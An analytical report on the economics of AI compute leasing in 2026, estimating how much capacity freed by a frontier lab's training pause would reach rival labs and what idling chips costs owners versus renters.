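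Moving a whole site from one company to another takes weeks. Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026 and expected to have all of it "within the month", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Based on the announcement, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by 1 June. The night before the announcement, xAI gave customers two weeks' notice that it was retiring eight models. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, wondered whether xAI had been running them at Colossus 1, but this is unconfirmed.

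SpaceX had already moved its training elsewhere, so this handover was probably about as fast as one can be. An owner that paused for a month would hardly have time to bring in a tenant. It would be more likely to use the capacity for its own customers, whose software already runs on its machines.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX is the best-documented case of an owner with spare chips. xAI had built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days, and by July 2025 the site held the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, more than its models needed. *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel* cites a Business Insider report on an internal memo in which Michael Nicolls, xAI's president, called the company's 11 percent GPU utilisation "embarrassingly low" and set a target of 50 percent. Because the industry average is only 35 to 45 percent, the measure probably reflects how much of the chips' theoretical speed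 the work achieved, so it isn't comparable with the New York Times figure.

SpaceX's first large tenant was Cursor, which trained its model Composer 2.5 on tens of thousands of xAI's GPUs, according to the same commentary. The two companies also agreed to improve Grok together. SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor and would owe $10 billion in fees if it gave the option up. It later bought Cursor, so the smaller developer that had trained a model on SpaceX's spare chips became part of SpaceX's AI business.

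Anthropic was the next customer, leasing more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. The lease soon extended to Colossus 2, where SpaceX had moved its own training. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's final prospectus in June described about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, which puts roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there at the time. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports, in French, that the prospectus acknowledged "operational complexity" in dividing capacity between customers and SpaceX's own training.

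SpaceX described the lease in its prospectus as a way to earn money from unused capacity, but Bloomberg's sources said the company had been unable to make Colossus 1 work for Grok. If the sources are right, the Colossus 1 lease is weak evidence of what an owner would do with a good training cluster, because Colossus 1 wasn't one. But the problems with Colossus 1 wouldn't explain why SpaceX also leased part of Colossus 2, the newer site it had chosen for its own training.

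It is also unclear how much the lease helped Anthropic train. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the compute mainly to run inference for Claude subscribers, while IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes it as capacity for both training and inference. The distinction matters less for Anthropic than for most tenants, because its software can move work between its suppliers' chips, and running inference on SpaceX's machines leaves more of its other chips free for training.

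*SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Reflection AI, a smaller developer, had also taken SpaceX capacity, through 2029. Google, which owns compute itself, became a customer too, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

| Tenant | What it rents from SpaceX | Monthly payment | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Tens of thousands of GPUs, before SpaceX bought the company | Not public | *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel*; Tesla Mag |
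| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion under the May terms; about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Reflection AI | Compute through 2029 | $150 million | Constantin |
| Google | Compute from October 2026 to June 2029 | $920 million | Kowalski; IBTimes UK |

SpaceX at first presented its lease with Anthropic as temporary. In late May, Musk described it as a 180-day arrangement that he had wanted to keep short because "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", as quoted in CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. A few days later, SpaceX had to tell the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) what it would do if Anthropic left. It answered that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or that it could use the chips for its own models.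 Owners rarely describe their plans for freed capacity first-hand, and SpaceX didn't mention leaving it idle. It was trying to persuade the SEC that it didn't depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make finding a new tenant sound easy.

Over the summer the company became more committed to renting out its compute. In August Musk temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report cited by IBTimes UK. He told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark performance, and warned that people who wasted GPUs could lose their jobs. The AI division lost nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter but made an operating profit of $431 million in the third, when it brought in 51.9 percent of SpaceX's revenue.

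Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). This is a forecast by Anthropic's supplier, not an order. If he is right, one rival wants almost six times SpaceX's entire compute capacity at the end of September, which was 1.7 gigawatts.

The leases have also reduced what SpaceX can decide, because the initial periods and the 90 days' notice bind SpaceX as well as the tenant. If Musk had decided at the start of December 2026 to halt all frontier work in SpaceX's data centres, he could have stopped Grok's training that day, but SpaceX would have had to let Anthropic keep using the machines it leased until the spring, or break its contracts.

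Musk has also claimed that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". An owner with that right could force a rival renting its compute to slow down, but there's no evidence of such a clause in the published terms. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and saw the clause as a new risk to Anthropic's supply of compute.

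### Google and its customers

Google rents out compute on a far larger scale and for much longer. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and in April 2026 Broadcom, which helps make them, disclosed about 3.5 gigawatts more, with deliveries starting in 2027. Ojha, in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, gives the reported value of the cloud deal as $200 billion over five years, more than 40 percent of Google Cloud's unfulfilled orders. The minimum in Anthropic's prospectus is lower, but either figure makes Anthropic one of Google's most important customers. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic does well.

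Google is unlikely to be able to idle capacity it has already promised. Withholding the machines would probably be a breach serious enough to let Anthropic leave its contract, and Google would earn nothing from what it didn't deliver. Google's exact duties aren't public, so there may be exceptions, such as emergencies or government orders. But if DeepMind's leaders and Google's management agreed on a pause tomorrow, they could apply it only to the chips DeepMind uses and to capacity Google hasn't yet sold.

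Even those chips could end up helping a competitor. Cloud contracts usually promise an amount of capacity rather than particular machines, so Google could use the chips from a stopped DeepMind run to fill its customers' orders sooner. It could also hand back capacity that it rents from others. Kowalski reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can end the contract on 90 days' notice from 2027. If DeepMind paused for a year, Google could move its work from SpaceX's machines to its own idle chips and save most of that rent. SpaceX would then have a large block of compute to lease, and Anthropic apparently wants more.

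Amazon has even less freedom with its largest AI site. When its Project Rainier data centre in Indiana opened in October 2025, it held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, all used to train Claude. Amazon owns the site, but stopping its own model development would not change what those chips do.

A company that owns its chips can decide what to do with unsold capacity without asking a supplier. Meta did this when it turned down Anthropic's request for capacity, though nothing suggests that it left the machines idle. Musk was initially reluctant to rent out SpaceX's compute, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, but by the summer the company was discussing a lease with Microsoft. No owner is known to have left a working training cluster idle to slow its AI development. An owner that wanted to do so would have to decide before signing any leases,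 since tenants could enforce them.

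## How much of the freed capacity reaches rivals

When a lab stops a training run, only part of the capacity it frees can end up speeding up a competitor. The machines first have to come onto the market. A frontier rival then has to get them ahead of everyone else who wants chips, and it has to use them to build better models and not just to serve more customers. The leaked capacity is what remains after these steps:

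leaked capacity = *F* × *ρ* × *φ* × *τ*

*F* is the capacity the lab frees, and *ρ* (rho) is the share of it that the lab or its supplier releases to the market. Frontier rivals buy a share *φ* (phi) of the released capacity and use a share *τ* (tau) of what they buy to advance capabilities, mostly by training. The leakage *L*, as a fraction of *F*, is therefore *ρ* × *φ* × *τ*.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a renter stops training and frees 0.5 gigawatts (GW), and its supplier offers all of it to other customers. Frontier rivals buy 60 percent, or 0.3 GW, and use half of that for training, so the leaked capacity is 0.15 GW. If the rivals were already training on 4 GW between them, their training capacity grows by 3.75 percent.

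| Who pauses, and what happens to the machines | *ρ* | *φ* | *τ* | Leaked capacity | Total frontier training (4.5 GW before the pause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A renter whose supplier finds new tenants for everything | 100% | 60% | 50% | 0.15 GW | 4.15 GW |
| A renter that keeps paying and leaves the machines idle | 0% | n/a | n/a | 0 | 4.0 GW |
| An owner that leaves the machines idle | 0% | n/a | n/a | 0 | 4.0 GW |
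| An owner that leases the machines out | 100% | 60% | 50% | 0.15 GW | 4.15 GW |

If a lab leases out machines it owns, just as much capacity reaches rivals as if it had rented those machines and given them up. Ownership affects the result only through *ρ*, and a renter with a long contract can also keep *ρ* at zero for a while.

The assumed 4 GW of rival training is on the high side. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated at the start of 2026 that all the AI chips it tracked would draw a little over 10 GW, and the frontier labs were probably using less than half of the world's compute. The total has grown a lot since then. If rivals had only 2 GW in training, the same leak would add 7.5 percent.

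The effect also depends on how many rivals share the leaked capacity. If four rivals each train on 1 GW and split the 0.15 GW equally, each gains 3.75 percent. If one of them takes all of it, that lab gains 15 percent, and it could be the lab that was already ahead.

### When a leak could outweigh the pause

None of the shares can exceed 100 percent, so the leaked capacity can't exceed *F*. In the example, total frontier training falls by 0.35 GW instead of 0.5 GW, so the leak removes 30 percent of the pause's effect. Even if every freed chip went into a rival's training run, the total would stay the same, so a leak can cancel the reduction in training capacity but can't turn it into an increase.

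This assumes that a chip does the same amount of work in any lab, which isn't true. xAI's GPU utilisation was 11 percent, compared with an industry average of 35 to 45 percent. If a lab that inefficient handed its chips to an average one, each chip would do 3.2 to 4.1 times as much work. With a leakage of 30 percent, rivals would then gain 95 to 123 percent of the training work that the pausing lab had given up, so the pause would achieve almost nothing or make things slightly worse. This is an extreme case, since a lab with the strongest models probably uses its chips much better than xAI did.

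A rival might also be less careful, so that each gigawatt of its training adds more danger. In the example, where 30 percent of the capacity leaks, the leak cancels the benefit of the pause if rivals' training is about 3.3 times as dangerous per gigawatt as the pausing lab's. At 60 percent leakage, a ratio of about 1.7 would cancel it. Nobody has measured this ratio. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals is likely to overestimate it, because a high ratio gives the lab a reason to keep training.

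The freed machines could also matter more than their number suggests if they give a rival enough connected chips in one place to start a very large run that might otherwise have to wait. Location limits this effect. *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026) compares compute to electricity, because a workload has to run where its data is, and a GPU in Virginia can't simply replace one in Frankfurt.

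### Rental prices and who buys

Rental prices are the best public evidence on how easily new users can be found for freed machines. They fell for most of 2024 and 2025. Belt and Thomas, who write for Boston Consulting Group, put the hourly rent of an H100 at around $8 at its peak in early 2024 and $1.96 in late 2025. By April 2026 it had risen to $2.64. One-year contract prices also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand capacity as sold out from February.

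The timing of a pause would have mattered a lot over these few months. A renter that gave up its H100s in October 2025 would have added them to a market where others could still rent one by the hour. Had it waited until February 2026, it would have offered its rivals chips that they couldn't get on demand anywhere else.

The market was still tightening in October, when one-year H100 rents were up 60 percent from a year earlier. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn figures showing that rents since January had risen 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the newer B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Old chips normally get cheaper, so this suggests that buyers were taking whatever they could find. 고 reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* that on 21 October a sales chief at the cloud company Nebius said he expected to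 sell all the capacity it would open in 2027, and that 2028 might be similar. Nebius makes money from high rents, so it has an interest in this forecast, but he also cited an auction the day before at which prices had risen.

Within weeks the reports changed. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". The Chinese financial news service 财联社 relayed its findings in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026). It reported that some multi-year rents had fallen 30 to 40 percent, that on-demand rents for the B200 had fallen 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, and that the chief executive of Featherless AI had just signed leases of three to five years at 20 percent below the October average. It attributes the falls to new American export controls, which left more chips on the US market for a time, and to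 weaker demand caused by higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres.

If rents are falling everywhere, *φ* is falling too, because rivals can already rent what they need elsewhere. But according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), Musk said that lots of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, while large clusters wired for training were getting more expensive, sometimes by a lot. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) gives the same account in English. A frontier lab that stopped a pretraining run would free the kind of cluster he said was getting more expensive.

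Musk rents out such clusters, so he isn't a neutral source. SpaceX did cut its asking price for short rentals of small clusters of Blackwell GPUs (the Nvidia generation that includes the B200) from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Analysts at New Street Research thought the cut only brought small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). If so, the cut is weak evidence of whether demand from large customers rose or fell.

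In one current example, SemiAnalysis reported on 25 November that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. *降幅约 20%~35%* (IT之家, 2026) reports that SpaceX had already begun offering capacity to other customers at roughly $5 an hour per GPU, for delivery as early as the start of 2027. Neither company has confirmed the plan not to renew, according to CafeF. If the report is right, SpaceX was looking for a new tenant while Anthropic was still paying, so the chips might spend almost no time idle between tenants and *ρ* would be close to 100 percent for that block.

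The size of the block also limits who can rent it. CafeF calculates that the 50,000 chips would bring in about $2.2 billion a year if SpaceX rented all of them out, or about $6.6 billion over a three-year contract. Cloud companies often ask for as much as 30 percent of a contract upfront, according to Hindustan Times, or almost $2 billion here. Instinct, one of the fastest-growing AI startups, had just raised $1 billion in its third funding round of the year. A startup of that size couldn't pay the deposit. The likely buyers are frontier labs, large cloud companies and a few rich corporations, so frontier labs would probably take a larger share of a big cluster than they have of the world's compute.

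Some large buyers wouldn't train models on the chips. A bank or a carmaker might need them for its own products, and a cloud company might rent them out in small lots. The cloud company could still supply a frontier lab indirectly if this freed a larger cluster elsewhere. Public information isn't enough to trace chips through these steps.

The share *τ* is slightly easier to estimate. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving customers, mostly training, research and internal use of its own models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides only an outsider's estimates of how five of the largest developers divide their compute between research, training and inference. Even chips that a rival buys to serve customers raise *τ* above zero if the rival would otherwise have moved other chips off training.

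The 60 and 50 percent in the example could therefore both be too low for a large modern cluster in a shortage. With 80 percent for *φ* and 70 percent for *τ*, the leakage would be 56 percent, and a pause would still have almost half its effect. For a few thousand older chips in the December market, 20 percent and 50 percent might be closer, giving a leakage of 10 percent. These are guesses, but they show that a single figure for the whole industry would miss how much the leakage depends on what kind of cluster a lab frees, and when.

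### Why a shortage increases leakage

A rival gains from a pause only if it ends up with compute that it wouldn't have had otherwise. Suppose a rival wants 20,000 GPUs, and several suppliers each have that many idle. If it rents the ones that a pausing lab gave up, another supplier's GPUs stay idle, and the amount of frontier training is the same as if the pausing lab had switched its chips off. The share *φ* should leave out rentals like this one.

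In a shortage, a rival that gets freed chips adds to its total compute, because there are almost no idle machines it could have used instead. Belt and Thomas put data-centre vacancy at 1 percent in July 2026, with customers having reserved about 92 percent of new capacity before it was built.

In a standard supply and demand model, suppose that when rents fall by 1 percent, buyers want *d* percent more compute and suppliers provide *s* percent less. The share of the released capacity that adds to everyone else's use is then *d* / (*d* + *s*). During a shortage, suppliers run every machine they have and build new ones as fast as they can, so a slightly lower rent hardly changes what they provide. *s* is then close to zero, and buyers absorb almost everything that a pause releases. When rents are already low, suppliers respond to a further fall by delaying new data centres and ordering fewer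 chips. If *s* is as large as *d*, half of the released capacity only replaces capacity that suppliers would otherwise have added.

Suppliers may be close to cutting back in late 2026. 财联社 warned that data-centre companies would have to reduce their chip orders if rents kept falling. World Journal notes that total AI spending, as measured by the firms OpenRouter and Ramp, has stalled, partly because customers haven't bought enough extra AI output to make up for lower prices. If that continues, a lab that gives up compute will add less to its rivals' fleets in 2027 than it would have in autumn 2026.

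Tenants also hold on to scarce machines during a shortage, so *ρ* falls as *φ* rises. But if a renter has to give up its cluster, for instance because the contract has run out, others will use almost all of it. For an owner, the choice between idling and leasing affects rivals most in a shortage, when they have the fewest alternatives.

Surplus chips aren't always easy to pass on, either. Belt and Thomas write that a company with reserved capacity it no longer needs can do little except sell it back to the supplier, because the resale market barely functions. Brokers and startups had begun to change this by December. But so few companies could take on a frontier lab's cluster that a lab could identify them before agreeing to release anything.

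### Chips that nobody has bought yet

The calculation so far has counted only installed chips, which are a shrinking part of the total. Epoch AI (2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate and no chips retire, chips that nobody has bought yet will provide about 60 percent of all AI compute a year from now (1 − 1/2.5) and 84 percent in two years. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which reports that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI compute.

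An owner that idles its data centres and also stops buying chips therefore creates a second leak. Suppose the owner in the example leaves its 0.5 GW idle for a year. Without the pause, its training fleet would have grown to 2.5 times its size, so it declines 0.75 GW of new chips (measured by the power today's chips would need for the same work, because newer ones do more per watt). If the manufacturer sells them all to others, and rivals take the same shares as before, 0.225 GW ends up in rivals' training. That is 50% more than the 0.15 GW that leaked from the renter's installed machines, even though the owner kept all its existing chips.

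This leak is small relative to the size of the market. The rivals' 4 GW would have grown 2.5-fold over the year anyway, to 10 GW, so an extra 0.225 GW adds 2.25 percent. The pause still reduces total frontier training from 11.25 GW to about 10.2 GW. A renter that gave up its installed machines and also stopped expanding would leak 0.375 GW, or 3.75 percent of its rivals' 10 GW.

For a short pause, the second leak is very small. In three months at the same rate, the owner would have added about 0.13 GW, and less than 0.04 GW of that would reach rivals' training. The owner has probably already contracted for most of that capacity, since large customers reserve it far in advance. A lab can't pass on chips it is still obliged to buy unless the manufacturer or another customer agrees to take them.

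Chips that a pausing lab declines would easily find other buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that for scaling to continue, the whole build-out of compute would have to speed up, when the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If total production can't grow quickly enough, labs can expand at their old pace only by taking chips from other customers or from each other. When a lab that owns its compute stops ordering chips, its rivals can get theirs sooner.

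Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If Google cancelled such an order, fewer labs could use the chips than if an owner cancelled an Nvidia order, because Anthropic is one of the few with software ready for TPUs. The factories could also make other chips instead, though this would take longer.

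The second leak is the main one for a renter on long contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts each year's new chips as additions to OpenAI's fleet, because OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts and so keeps its older chips for years.

An owner can keep its new chips from going to rivals by taking delivery and leaving them idle along with the old ones. But it then resumes training with 2.5 times the compute it had, and this sudden restart makes a long pause less safe. The owner also has to pay for the unused chips, and its pause looks more like stockpiling the longer it lasts.

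### How much faster a rival would go

Extra compute speeds up a rival's progress less than proportionally. In Gan's model, the pace of progress grows with the square root of research compute, so a rival with 3.75 percent more compute goes about 1.9 percent faster and finishes a year's work about a week sooner. If a single rival got the whole 0.15 GW, it would have 15 percent more compute, go about 7 percent faster, and finish a year's work three and a half weeks sooner.

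There are two reasons to expect diminishing returns like these. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because teams working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. Good ideas also become harder to find as technology improves. Both effects reduce the benefit a rival gets from freed chips, but the model doesn't determine by how much.

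*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates to relate compute to capability, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimates that capability rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective training compute. Ten times as much compute would then add about 15 points, and 3.75 percent more would add about 0.24 points. The estimate depends on algorithmic improvements helping small and large models equally, which the paper lists as a weakness of the data.

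The paper also counts a lab's AI researchers as its inference compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of its models. So in the illustrative example, *τ* should be above 50 percent if rivals used the other half of the purchased capacity to run models for their own staff.

The size of this effect depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labs can substitute research labour for compute, and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the baseline version, the two are strong substitutes, so a lab with few chips can compensate with more or better researchers. In the version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so a lab with too few chips makes little progress however good its researchers are.

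If the second version is right, leaked chips would most help rivals that have plenty of talent but too little compute, as most frontier labs do in 2026. A rival's speed could then rise almost in proportion to its compute, so 15 percent more compute would make it almost 15 percent faster. Both versions used thin data, especially on research compute and wages.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the time horizon, roughly the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its model, more compute allows larger training runs, which produce better models, and more experiments, which produce better algorithms. If training and experiment compute grow at similar rates, the time horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving compute growth would then halve the time horizon's growth, or cut it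 by about 45 percent if the number of human researchers kept rising.

In this model, a one-off gain in compute gives a rival a head start, not a permanently faster pace. A rival whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year gains 3.75 percent in about two weeks, so the leak in the example would put rivals about two weeks ahead. If a single rival got all of it, the head start would be about eight weeks. To slow the field for longer, a pause has to reduce how fast total compute grows, and an owner that idles its machines does this only partly if others buy the chips it declined.

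## What a pause costs an owner and a renter

A pause reduces frontier training most when nobody else gets the freed machines, but the lab then has computers that earn nothing. Whether an owner can bear this more easily than a renter, as seems natural, depends on which costs the pause itself causes.

### Sunk, running and opportunity costs

A sunk cost is money that a lab has already spent or must pay whatever it decides. The price an owner paid for its chips is mostly sunk, as is the rent on a take-or-pay contract, and stopping a training run doesn't change either one.

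A lab that switches off its chips saves their running costs, which are mostly for electricity. It still has to pay its researchers during a pause, but it can give them other work. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it was moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

The opportunity cost is what the chips would have earned in their best alternative use, such as rent from another company. It is easy to overlook because the lab never gets a bill for it, but for idle chips it is usually much larger than the running cost.

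Accountants spread the price of a chip over its working life and call each year's share depreciation. An owner records the same depreciation whether its chips are busy or idle, so a pause doesn't cause it. Adding depreciation to the lost rent would also count the machines twice, because the rent is how an owner earns back what it paid.

### Six weeks with 100,000 idle chips

Suppose a lab stops a training run on 100,000 H100s and switches them off for six weeks (1,008 hours). In late November 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The lab forgoes about $297 million in rent (100,000 × 1,008 × $2.95).

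The pause also saves electricity, which offsets part of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 needs 340 megawatts for about 230,000 chips, so 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, the saving over six weeks is about $9 million, which leaves a net cost of $288 million.

Depreciation gives a much lower figure. Colossus 1 cost about $12.9 billion, or $5.6 billion for every 100,000 chips. Spread evenly over six years, that $5.6 billion comes to about $108 million in six weeks, little more than a third of the lost rent. Asianet Newsable reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents for every GPU it tracked were 9 to 143 percent higher than under a straight-line decline over six years. So a lab that judged the cost of a pause from its accounts would probably underestimate it.

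The H100 is an old chip, and a lab is more likely to run its largest training jobs on newer ones, which cost far more to leave idle.

| Chip | Rent per hour, late November 2026 | Rent forgone by idling 100,000 chips for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $297 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | $694 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $960 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $1,094 million |

These rates are rough. EconoTimes calls them "implied" prices without naming the index behind them, and the H200 rate had jumped 14.7 percent in a week. SpaceX was offering H200s at about $5 an hour around the same time. Even for the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found in October that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53. Idling 100,000 H100s would cost $276 million at the first price and $356 million at the second.

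The lab probably couldn't collect all of this rent. A new tenant needs weeks to move in, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, so a six-week pause might bring in only three weeks of payments. Offering 100,000 chips at once could also lower the price.

A lab with customers waiting, however, gives up more than rent. Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, $297 million of compute would bring in at most about $2 billion. Such a lab's best use of freed chips is probably its own business, whether it owns them or not.

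Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $1.4 billion every six weeks. Idling all of that compute would have cost four to five times as much as idling 100,000 H100s.

Year-round precautions can cost more than a short pause. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute use, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to everything running on 100,000 H100s, OpenAI would need another 20,000 to do the same work, at about $517 million a year. An owner and a renter would both have to get those extra chips.

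### The same chips in four hands

The table below compares four companies that each control 100,000 H100s and stop training on them for six weeks. It assumes that the renters pay $2.95 an hour per GPU, including electricity, and could sublease at the same price if their contracts allowed it.

| Who controls the chips | Cash over the six weeks | What it gives up by leaving them idle | Who decides what they do |
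|---|---|---|---|
| Owner that leaves them idle | None | $288 million | The owner |
| Owner that leases them out | $288 million in | Nothing, as they aren't idle | The tenant, until the lease ends |
| Renter on take-or-pay that may not sublease | $297 million out | No outside rent, only its own use of the chips | The renter |
| Renter that may sublease | $297 million out, and the same back if it subleases | $297 million | The renter, or its subtenant |

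An owner that leaves the chips idle gives up $288 million, and a renter that could sublease them but doesn't gives up $297 million. The $9 million difference is the cost of the electricity that idle chips don't use, which the owner saves but a renter's landlord keeps. That is 3 percent of the rent, so where resale is possible, idling costs an owner and a renter almost the same.

The price in the renter's contract does not change what the pause costs it. Suppose it signed in March 2026, when SemiAnalysis put one-year rents at $2.35. It would owe $237 million for the six weeks, and it would still give up the $297 million that a subtenant would pay by leaving the chips idle. With such a cheap contract, it could have made a $60 million profit by subleasing, just as an owner who bought its chips cheaply makes more by leasing them out.

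A renter that may not sublease spends the same $297 million whether or not it uses the chips, so leaving them idle costs it nothing extra unless it has a use for them itself. If the aim is to keep chips away from rivals, a ban on subleasing helps because it removes the temptation to sell the compute, which an owner faces throughout the pause.

The renter's right to resell is often worth less than the table suggests. Belt and Thomas mention SF Compute, a GPU cluster marketplace with built-in resale, but they treat it as an exception. An owner can offer its chips to anyone, so it can more easily earn money from idle machines and gives up more income by leaving them unused.

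### Who lent the money

An owner and a renter lose about the same amount by idling their chips, but the renter pays it out in cash, while the owner only forgoes income. A renter can therefore run out of money during a pause by paying rent, whereas lost income would cause an owner to run out only if it needed that income to pay its bills.

Debt can create such bills. Belt and Thomas's estimate of data centres' borrowing costs assumes that owners borrow 70 percent of the cost and repay it over four and a half years. For the $5.6 billion cluster, the loan would be about $3.9 billion. At an assumed interest rate of 8 percent, the owner would have to pay about $137 million in the first six weeks, a little under half of what the renter pays. An owner that bought the chips with its profits would owe nothing.

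Google and Meta are close to that position because they can draw on large advertising profits. According to Belt and Thomas, AI data centre construction has until recently relied heavily on the largest cloud companies' own money, though they expect borrowing to grow quickly.

SpaceX also owns its data centres, but its finances look different. Musk said it had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its AI data centres, Asianet Newsable reported. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year in rent at full delivery, based on the prospectus passage in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX could stop training its own models without losing this income, but it could hardly afford to leave the leased machines idle as well.

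Because lenders to data centres rely heavily on customers' contracts, they have little reason to object if a tenant stops training but keeps paying. But if an owner turned away paying tenants to keep its chips idle, its lender would lose part of what secures the loan.

Anthropic's debts work in a similar way, although most are not on its own books. Forkast reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $71 billion of debt for the vehicles that lease Google's TPUs to Anthropic. The $71 billion probably includes a second, $36 billion deal that Forkast calls preliminary, since the first vehicle owes only about $35 billion. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, according to capefearadvisors.

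If Anthropic paused and kept paying, these lenders would lose nothing. If it stopped paying, the vehicle would have to find another tenant for the TPUs, which few labs have the software to use, and Broadcom would have to cover much of any loss. UA.News reports that Broadcom is also offering up to $42 billion to finance Anthropic's infrastructure, the most of any supplier, followed by Google with $20 billion and Amazon with $15 billion. If Anthropic paused, it would have to explain itself to companies that both supply and finance it, two of which compete with it. An owner that paid for its own chips would not have suppliers who are also its financiers.

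### How long the money lasts

How long a renter can sustain a pause depends on the size of its bills and how much of its income the pause would threaten. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements have no fixed amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

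| Company | Spending or commitments | Money to meet them | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner) | $40 billion of debt for GPUs and data centres | Rent of about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic at full delivery | Asianet Newsable; Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic (renter) | $900.9 billion through 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the first year | $33 billion of revenue in nine months; $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June | EconoTimes; Mint; thezvi |

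Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $67 billion a year. If a long pause froze revenue at that level, it would fall slightly short of the first year's compute commitments. After that, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, so the gap would widen to about $50 billion a year, before salaries and the fees Anthropic pays companies that resell its models. The cash it held in June would probably cover all this for about two years, and the $81 billion it raised in its IPO would extend that.

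This estimate is crude. Customers might leave for newer models, in which case revenue would fall instead of staying flat, and some of the commitments may be negotiable. But the estimate suggests that Anthropic could afford a pause of several months, even though it owns almost none of its compute. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. A pause would use up part of that margin.

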